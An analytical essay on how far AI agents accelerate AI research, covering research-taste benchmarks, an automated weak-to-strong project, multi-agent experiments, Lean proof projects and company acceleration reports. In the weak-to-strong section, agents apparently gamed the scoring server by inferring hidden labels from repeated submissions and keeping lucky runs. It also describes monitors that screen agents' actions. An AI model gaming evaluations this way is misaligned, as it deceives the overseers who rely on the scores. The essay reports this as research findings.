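Experts remained better at one important part of research taste, judging whether a result is more than noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In the learning-rate example at the start of this subject, where a tiny gain could easily be noise, failing to repeat the experiment could lead a laboratory to adopt a useless change.

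Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model compare 540 of the AI systems' final solutions with the research literature. None contained a structurally new component, and most adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts. The experts did not invent anything either, so this result does not show that AI lacks a talent that people have. Of the experts' solutions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. A task that takes 40 chip-hours may not need a new idea, so the test cannot settle whether AI could have one.

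The models also had a scoring program that gave quick, reliable feedback, which researchers on real projects often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The model had to build its own test, often using public data as a guess at the hidden data. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the scoring program, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

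### Real decisions and predicted results

Anthropic tested models' judgement on decisions from its own research. It searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude on open-ended problems, from January to March 2026, for moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of 129 cases, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

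These numbers would be misleading as a general comparison, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to the same model, human decisions would have to be poor more than two-thirds of the time for the model to win half of all comparisons. The judge was also a Claude model, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving than that they match human researchers.

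Another way to run fewer experiments is to predict how they will turn out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models predicted from descriptions of two research ideas which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Specialised training seems to help. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained for the purpose were at least as good as frontier models. However, the models ranked finished ideas, and the test did not establish how much the rankings would help someone still choosing what to try.

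*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026) uses records of more than 2,600 experiments that took over 171,000 chip-hours. When language models could draw on lessons from earlier experiments of the same type, they ranked new experiments more accurately, and an automated research system using their predictions achieved a 15.8% larger best gain with the same number of trials. Lessons from other types of experiment increased the best gain by 11.6%. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching models or having the model think longer.

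A record of past experiments sometimes helped more than greater intelligence did, which supports part of what Chollet and other critics say about individual intelligence. But frontier companies already own such records and can give them to their AI systems.

### A whole project, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic published a research project that AI agents had carried out from hypothesis to result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the project in enough detail to tell the agents' work apart from the people's.

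The problem comes from AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements less reliable than the systems' own. The team imitated this with two language models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a more capable student with 4 billion. The teacher labels training examples but often mislabels them, and the aim is to train the student on these labels to become much better than the teacher.

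People chose the problem, the two models and the data, mainly pairs of chatbot replies from which the student had to pick the better one. They removed the correct labels from the agents' computers and put the scoring program on a separate server. They also supplied code for training the models and for several methods that other researchers had published.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

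gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's labels that is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23.

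The team then gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, different, vaguely worded directions to explore. After that, the agents decided what to do. A typical agent formed a hypothesis, tried to test it with little compute, wrote the code and trained the student, which took less than two hours each time. It sent the student's answers to the server, received a score and chose its next experiment. It could also read what the other agents had found. The agents had done worse in earlier trials, when the team prescribed a fixed series of steps.

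One of the agents' methods trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, on the theory that these would contain fewer mistakes, and then on all the labels with a lower learning rate. It recovered 0.68 of the gap. A more complicated method estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, corrected the labels accordingly, and recovered 0.78. The best method reached 0.97 after five days, by which time the agents had worked a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

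The comparison with people is less one-sided than the scores of 0.97 for the agents and 0.23 for the two researchers suggest. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the task, a seventh of the agents' total. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and several of their successes came from directions that the team had expected to fail.

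The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which anyone on the team had predicted. Because they could submit answers as often as they liked, they could change a single answer and work out the correct label from whether the score rose. Some trained the student from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. In a version of the task about checking computer programs, they ignored the teacher and ran the programs to find out which were right.

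The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming problems, but the other worked only on mathematics. The team also tried a method that had scored 0.78 with the company's real training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. Performance rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that the way they adapted the method was at fault, and they tried only this one. A laboratory benefits from a discovery about small models only if it also helps with large ones, which nobody has yet shown here.

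### Papers and bugs

Some systems also choose the research question. Lu and colleagues described one in *Nature* in March 2026 that produces complete research papers. Chan and colleagues point to a pipeline of this kind that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept more tentative work than the main conference. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to discuss, not whether it improves later AI systems, and most human papers wouldn't do that either.

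AI systems still have trouble finding out why something has gone wrong. OpenAI tests its models on bugs from its own research, and Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not solve some that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. A model that can make code run 52 times as fast may therefore still get stuck on an unfamiliar fault. This matters more to a laboratory than an average score suggests, because a single unexplained fault can hold up a training run that everyone else is waiting for.

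### What people supplied

The experiments measure what AI does once other people have provided part of what research needs. The table lists who provided what.

| Experiment | Who chose the problem | Who or what scored the result | Code at the start | Who paid for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-speed test | Anthropic | Anthropic's timing and correctness checks | A working training program | Anthropic |
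| NanoGPT | A public contest | The contest's rules | The contest's 78th record | METR |
| PostTrainBench | Rank and colleagues | Existing benchmarks | None | Rank and colleagues |
| Time horizons | METR | METR | Varies by task | METR |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | Jaffe and Sherburn's scoring program | Task files, plus a coding system | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| 129 research decisions | Anthropic's researchers | A Claude model | Work from the session so far | No new experiments |
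| Predicting results | Earlier researchers | Results of earlier experiments | None needed | Mostly earlier researchers |
| Weak-to-strong project | Wen and colleagues | Wen and colleagues' server | Published methods and training code | Anthropic |
| Automated paper | The AI system | Workshop reviewers | The developers' pipeline | The developers |

Research draws on minds, accumulated knowledge, institutions and tools. In these tests, the AI systems did most of the thinking and drew on knowledge from their training. People provided nearly all the tools and filled the role of an institution by deciding which problem to use the chips on and what would count as success.

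That arrangement makes the tests useful for judging the claim that intelligence is not what limits AI research. In TasteVal, every model had the same chip, time and coding system, so only the model designing the experiments changed. The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, an increase of about 85 times. At least on small problems with quick feedback, a more intelligent model gets far more out of the same hardware.

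It is less clear how much this would help on large problems. The TasteVal tasks need only one chip, and their experiments run one at a time, whereas a frontier laboratory runs many at once on thousands of chips. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, as the weak-to-strong project found.

AI has done worst at deciding what to work on and how to measure success, which a research programme also requires. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed. Hiding the scoring program in TasteVal roughly halved a model's efficiency, and the agents in the weak-to-strong project exploited weaknesses in a scoring program that experienced researchers had tried hard to protect. A system that chose its own measure of success could spend months improving a number that had little to do with better AI, and might not detect the mistake.

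Preparation also takes time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task. If people had to do that much work for every 40-hour experiment, AI would save them very little time. But they spend less time per experiment when many agents can use the same preparation. In the weak-to-strong project, one set of data and one scoring server supported 800 hours of research. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in AI safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

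Junior researchers also work mostly on problems that someone else has prepared. A system that can do only this could still speed up a laboratory with plenty of problems like making training code faster or finding better data. How much it helps would depend on how much of the laboratory's progress comes from problems that people can specify and score in advance.

To test whether AI could run the whole programme, a company would have to let a system choose its own problems for several months on a fixed budget, then use its discoveries to train a large model. The company could compare that model with one human researchers had developed on the same budget. None of these experiments comes close. The longest lasted days, and in nearly all of them people had already decided what counted as a better result.

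## Experiments on groups of AI agents working together

A laboratory with thousands of agents would need a way to divide the work, pass on results and catch mistakes, as well as capable researchers. If agents cannot coordinate in these ways, a million copies of a good researcher may achieve little more than a few would.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence as a group producing something better than its best member could alone, without a hierarchy or procedure laid down in advance. If fᵢ(x) is agent i's answer to problem x, and g is the answer that n agents reach under an interaction structure I, the condition is

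g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

The structure matters because agents that never read each other's work are only making n separate attempts, however capable each agent is. The condition is also stricter than the measure Woolley and colleagues used for human groups, which was whether groups that did well on one task also did well on others.

### Millions of agents on a social network

Li and colleagues tested agents on Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post problems for the others to respond to. The hardest problems were 2,158 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Many Moltbook agents run on these two models, but only 0.19% of the questions received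 at least one comment containing the right answer. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14%.

The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions got three right, while GPT-5.2 alone got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. But GPT-5.2 got only three of the same 35 right in another run, so the sample is too small to show that discussion made the answers worse.

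The agents did better on an easier task when they attempted it. Each post contained a school arithmetic question, and the planted agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no comments from other agents. Agents tried to solve a problem in 12 comments, and 11 of those were correct. The researchers also asked agents to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number. Of 50 such posts, 35 received no response, and only 6 of the 17 comments gave the right next number.

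Moltbook's agents could often combine information from several sources, but they rarely did. They were free to ignore questions, whereas the single models had to answer every one. A company would assign tasks to its agents, which would remove the most common failure on Moltbook.

*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform, Moltbook, from January to March 2026. Only 174,458 of its 1.6 million registered agents appeared in the record of posts and comments, and 93.5% of posts had no replies. In the discussions that did occur, a few very active agents attracted comments from others that did not engage with each other. On an index of how equally group members take part, Moltbook scored 0.413, compared with 0.524 for Reddit and 0.691 for people meeting face to face. However,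 two-thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of being a puppet account, such as duplicated posts, so Moltbook is a poor sample of independent agents.

Lu and colleagues argue that the pattern of connections between agents, rather than their intelligence, limits a society of agents. They ran 1,040 simulations in which simple rule-following agents could adopt a new norm. When 5% of the agents held the norm at the start, it spread to about 91% of agents connected in pairs, but less than 2% of agents in groups of three that followed the majority. When 15% held it at the start, it spread to 97% of the agents in groups of three.

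The team then put 22 language models into similar arrangements. The participation index was almost the same for every model, which is unsurprising because the researchers had fixed who talked to whom. But the share of agents that adopted the norm ranged from about 0% for GLM-5 to about 100% for GPT-5.4, so the choice of model mattered a great deal, contrary to the team's conclusion. Spreading a norm is also very different from solving a research problem.

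### Better rules or a better model

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested whether a group with a problem to solve gains more from better rules or from a better model, which neither of the studies above did. It defines an institution as a set of rules about who sees and reports what, which reports count, how the group updates its shared record, and how the agent that makes the final decision sees that record.

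One game has 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each with one clue, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Worker agents see some of the cards and report them, and a final agent chooses an answer. Under the best rules, four workers each saw four different cards. A check compared every report with the card the worker had seen, and the valid reports went into a single table. When three workers saw two cards each, the table contained about a third of the decisive clues and accuracy was 26%. With all the clues in the table, accuracy was 100%.

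Han compared a small model with good rules (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) with a larger model without them (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters). Both setups used the same number of model calls. The table gives the results of this and several other tests, with differences in percentage points.

| What went wrong | Change of rules | Effect of the rules | Effect of more intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
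| Clues scattered among agents | Hand out every card, check the reports and pool them | Small model beat the larger one by 58 points | The larger model still lacked clues |
| Invalid records in the shared pool | Check each record before admitting it | 100% correct, against 0% | Repeated reasoning did not help |
| Several reports repeating one mistake | Check each report against an exact record | Small model beat the larger one by 68 points | Voting and debate kept the mistake |
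| Simulated agents lying for private gain | Inspect 10% of reports | Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 53.5% | More capable agents reached about 40% |
| Outdated information | Keep one current record | 15 to 30 points more gain than from a broken version of the rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rule |

The rules helped most when the agents lacked information or had no way to tell good information from bad. A more intelligent model still can't use information it never receives. If several agents repeat the same mistake, a vote makes the mistake look more credible, which is a serious risk for a laboratory full of copies of one model with the same weaknesses. Checks also have to examine what a report says. When Han accepted any report in the correct format, accuracy was 50 points lower than when the report had to match the original record.

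Among simulated agents with a built-in motive to lie, penalties had no effect when inspectors could not tell which reports were false. When Han gave real Llama and Mistral models the opportunity to lie in 2,400 decisions, they reported honestly every time.

Newer models needed some of the rules less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with working rules than with broken ones at updating old information, identifying the expert agent, or dealing with unreliable reports. Han attributes this to the model's ability to work out from the raw text what the rules would have supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained a little from working rules, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Each combination had only ten trials, and none covered the scattered clues or the repeated mistakes, where the rules had helped the small Llama model so much.

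Extra organisation can also lower accuracy. In another test, Han gave models the same evidence either as ordinary passages in order or as a structured shared record. Accuracy was about 7 points lower with the structured record.

### Debate inside one model

If stronger models need fewer rules, one reason may be that a single model can do some of a group's work. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the debate-like reasoning that Evans and colleagues cite as evidence that intelligence is social. On 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include a question followed by its answer than that of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without the training in reasoning, after adjusting for length. For one chemistry problem, another language model identified five "voices" in R1's reasoning, including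 a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

To test whether such reasoning helps, the team amplified a pattern inside a smaller model that is active when people express surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!". The model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) But the model also checked its work much more often, so the improvement may come more from checking than from conflicting opinions.

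Genewein and colleagues consider much larger groups, such as companies run entirely by AI agents. They suggest that such a company could itself act as an agent, with beliefs and aims that none of its members has. Human companies need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

They also point out that human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from having different specialists. AI agents can work in parallel, but today's "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions. It is an open question how much a group of copies of one model can gain from this kind of variety.

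### Three large teams that succeeded

The largest successes of agent teams so far are in mathematics. All three projects below used Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. A program then checks every step.

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995. They had to fill in every step that human mathematicians skip, which took 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

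The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions to find earlier results they could reuse. Peng gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

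DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, concludes that agents' environments matter as much as the models. The group stands to benefit from that conclusion, and this was not a controlled experiment. But the failures it describes, lost information and duplicated work, are the ones to expect, given Han's results, when a group has no reliable shared record.

People did more of the organising in the second project. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

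The agents started from a blueprint that divided the proof into 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. Lean checked every logical step, and the work revealed that a published proof of one important theorem relied on a false claim. Other proofs of that theorem were still valid, so the classification still held. But Axiom's mathematicians developed a new argument from work published in 1976, and the company's AI system formalised it.

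In the third project, the agents had no finished proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could become infinite in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a project in which staff played a large role in directing groups of AI agents. Staff started the project after hearing rumours that other people had solved two famous problems. They had some groups try to prove that smooth solutions to the equations can break down, and others try to prove that they can't. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They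 encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. Derex and Boyd found a similar pattern in experiments with people, where partly separated groups did better than fully connected ones.

The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

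The agents produced about 130 billion tokens. At 500,000 tokens per working day, the figure Chan and colleagues used, that is 260,000 days, or roughly 1,000 years of work for one person. Much of it may have been repetition or dead ends, but the agents fit it into four days only because they could do most of it in parallel. It is hard to tell how much the organisation contributed, because staff also switched to a better version of the model during the run.

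### Why mathematics is an easier setting

Lean largely solves the problem of trust. In the made-up laboratory of 2,000 people, agents sent the staff far more results than they could check. In a Lean project, a computer checks each proof, so nobody needs to know which agent produced it or how reliable that agent usually is. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

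AI research has no such checker. Even after 24 training runs, the researcher testing a new learning-rate schedule could not be sure the gain was more than noise. An agent that gets a lucky result can report it honestly, and other agents can spend weeks building on it. Han's rules worked so well partly because every report had an exact record to check it against. A claim that a method will work on a much larger model can't be checked this way until somebody trains that model.

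Mathematical work is also easier to divide among agents than AI research. A theorem stays true whatever the other agents prove, so dozens of agents can work on different branches of a graph and rely on each other's results. Improvements to a training recipe can cancel each other out, so a laboratory also has to test them together.

AI agents need chips to test their research ideas. An agent working on a proof uses chips mainly to think and to run the proof checker, whereas an agent doing AI research may have to wait days for a training run to finish. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments. Ten thousand of them could think of ideas in parallel but would then have to wait for the same chips to test them.

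People still have to check whether Lean code states the right problem. When OpenAI announced a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics, five outside physicists had to confirm that the Lean code matched the problem. They gave their verdict 15 days after the announcement, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. People need to settle this only once for each mathematical theorem, but almost every AI research project needs a new decision about what to measure, and AI models have so far been poor at designing evaluations. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall if AI systems produce new ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them.

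At first, teams of agents will probably be most useful for the parts of AI research that software can check, such as making a program run faster. They will probably be less useful for choosing research directions or judging small gains in large models.

### Where the agents' institutions came from

Moltbook's agents could communicate with millions of potential partners, but they did not organise themselves to solve the problems the researchers posted. People designed most of the institutions that the successful teams used. Peng and his colleagues designed the platform that kept track of the theorems, Axiom's staff supplied the blueprint, and OpenAI's staff decided when groups should work separately and when they should share ideas. A large human community also built Lean and its library.

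Agents can take over some of this organising. In the Fermat project, they chose which theorem to prove next. A later Axiom project translated about 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry and related mathematics into Lean. Staff imposed only a loose hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks to do in parallel. Mehta adds, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that a human expert first had to teach the agents good taste. Choosing tasks within a structure is much easier than inventing the structure, and none of these projects required agents to create their own way of deciding which results to trust.

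An AI company doesn't need agents that can build institutions from nothing, because it can let them use its existing ones. An institution made of software is also cheap to reuse. In a small follow-up to the Fermat project, Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise another well-known theorem, about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions.

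Critics are therefore right that capable agents can fail without good institutions, but this is a weak reason to expect little from AI inside a company that already has them. Agents doing AI research would have more difficulty getting a check on their work as reliable as Lean's check of proofs, because human AI laboratories don't have one either.

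## What AI companies and their researchers report

AI companies already have the institutions that Moltbook's agents lacked. They have managers, shared records, experienced staff and enormous numbers of chips, and they have been adding AI to their work for several years. If capable AI improves research mainly when good institutions surround it, these companies' research should show the improvement. But the companies hold most of the evidence. Toner and colleagues point out that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, and each company measures something different.

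### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on internal records of people's work, including messages on Slack, and graded the work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5:

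- At AL0, AI plays no part.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without human involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

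Anthropic's own models did the grading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method. A grader with the same upward bias in both months could not have produced such a steep rise, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level. The records may also favour AI, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who spends an afternoon realising that a project is a dead end may leave only one sentence on Slack.

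The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

Anthropic also reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks. If each agent had been as good as a human researcher, and progress rose in proportion to labour, Anthropic would have been developing AI many times faster than before. No estimate for the company as a whole comes near that. Either the agents were much less capable than human researchers, or extra labour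 speeds up progress much less than proportionally when chips and good ideas are scarce, and probably both are true.

With so many agents, people can't check most of what they do. A software monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which staff see about 50. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but a laboratory that wanted to check its agents' findings would face the same shortage of staff time.

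### From code to progress

Anthropic has released three other figures about its own speed, which seem at first to conflict. It reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026, it asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI models, and the median answer was about four times as much. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

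| What Anthropic measured | When | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | The same measure in 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff members' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | The same people without AI | 4 times (median) |
| Speed of the company's AI research | August 2026 | The same research without AI | Less than 2 times |

The dates differ by several months, during which the models improved, and the first row has a different baseline from the other two. More importantly, the rows measure different things. Code is only part of a person's output, and that output is only part of a company's progress, so some of the gain is lost at each step.

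Anthropic itself thinks that eight times almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that the extra code is worth less than the code people would have written anyway. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Counting the fixes as four years of output would be misleading, since nobody would have spent that long on them. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. Such work can be useful, but most of it was presumably low priority.

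People also have to review code before Anthropic uses it, and the company reports that this review has become a new bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. It now has Claude read every proposed change first. When the company tested this process on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot's website and missed the rest. Catching that third would have been valuable, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs.

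Someone who writes experiments four times as fast will not get results four times as fast if the company has the same number of chips to run them on. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which makes choosing between them more important. The company says people are still better than Claude at choosing what to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

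Even if AI greatly speeds up coding, the whole project may speed up much less. In a hypothetical 100-day project, writing code takes 40 days, reviewing it and deciding what to do next takes 20, and waiting for experiments takes 40. If AI makes writing the code eight times as fast, that part takes 5 days and the whole project takes 65, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If there is also more code to review, so that reviewing and deciding take 30 days, the speed-up falls to about 1.3 times.

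Anthropic expects the gains to keep growing even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It argues that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who leave the rest to Claude can direct much more research. If the share is 5% and the rest took no time, research could be up to 20 times as fast, but the rest does take time because experiments need chips. In the same article, the company writes that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. This is close to François Chollet's view. Anthropic uses it to argue that most research does not need genius and that AI can therefore do it, but it is also a reason to expect that faster thinking alone will not make research 20 times as fast.

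### An outside look at Anthropic

The most thorough study of a company's overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 key people and saw internal data on compute, algorithms and staff numbers, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and employee surveys.

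METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published case for this estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report at length.

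A faster rise could have causes other than AI, so METR looked for them. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. If that is right, other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the overall rate did. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs and that half continued at its old pace, everything else, such as algorithms and data, would have had to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. However, companies also use chips for experiments, and growth in that use could still have contributed.

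Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably been important in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised it by a factor of about 1.8. This is close to what Anthropic said in August, but the baselines differ. Anthropic compared its research with the same research without AI, while METR compared it with a period in which researchers were already using chatbots and early coding agents. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read a private version of the August report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

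People were still in charge of the research. Employees told METR that AI sped up the work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So a doubling, if it happened, came from systems that were not yet human-level researchers, working inside a human institution.

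Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is different from a company's. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, objecting to the size of a staff survey and how the company had framed its questions. It also said the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

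The doubling itself may be an overestimate. Benchmarks consist of tasks that software or a language model can grade. If AI research has become much better at producing models that do well on such tasks, progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that the older data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The recent data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Without unreleased models, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. If strong unreleased models from 2024 are missing from the data, some of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 may come from how METR made the comparison.

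Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said explaining what drives the speed-up would help competitors and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is slightly easier because the result went against what its team had expected. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

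METR saw no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it had little confidence in its final conclusion.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published a lot about how its researchers use agents but no overall estimate of how much agents speed up its progress. In January 2026 the median researcher used agents only modestly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI could have sold that computing power or used it for experiments, so managers evidently think the agents are worth a great deal, though individual researchers might use less if they had to pay.

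For every eight-hour day of human work in its research organisation, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents. That is 24.8 hours, or slightly more than one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. But the figure measures running time, so an agent that runs all night on a failed idea adds as much to it as one that runs for the same time and finds a useful improvement.

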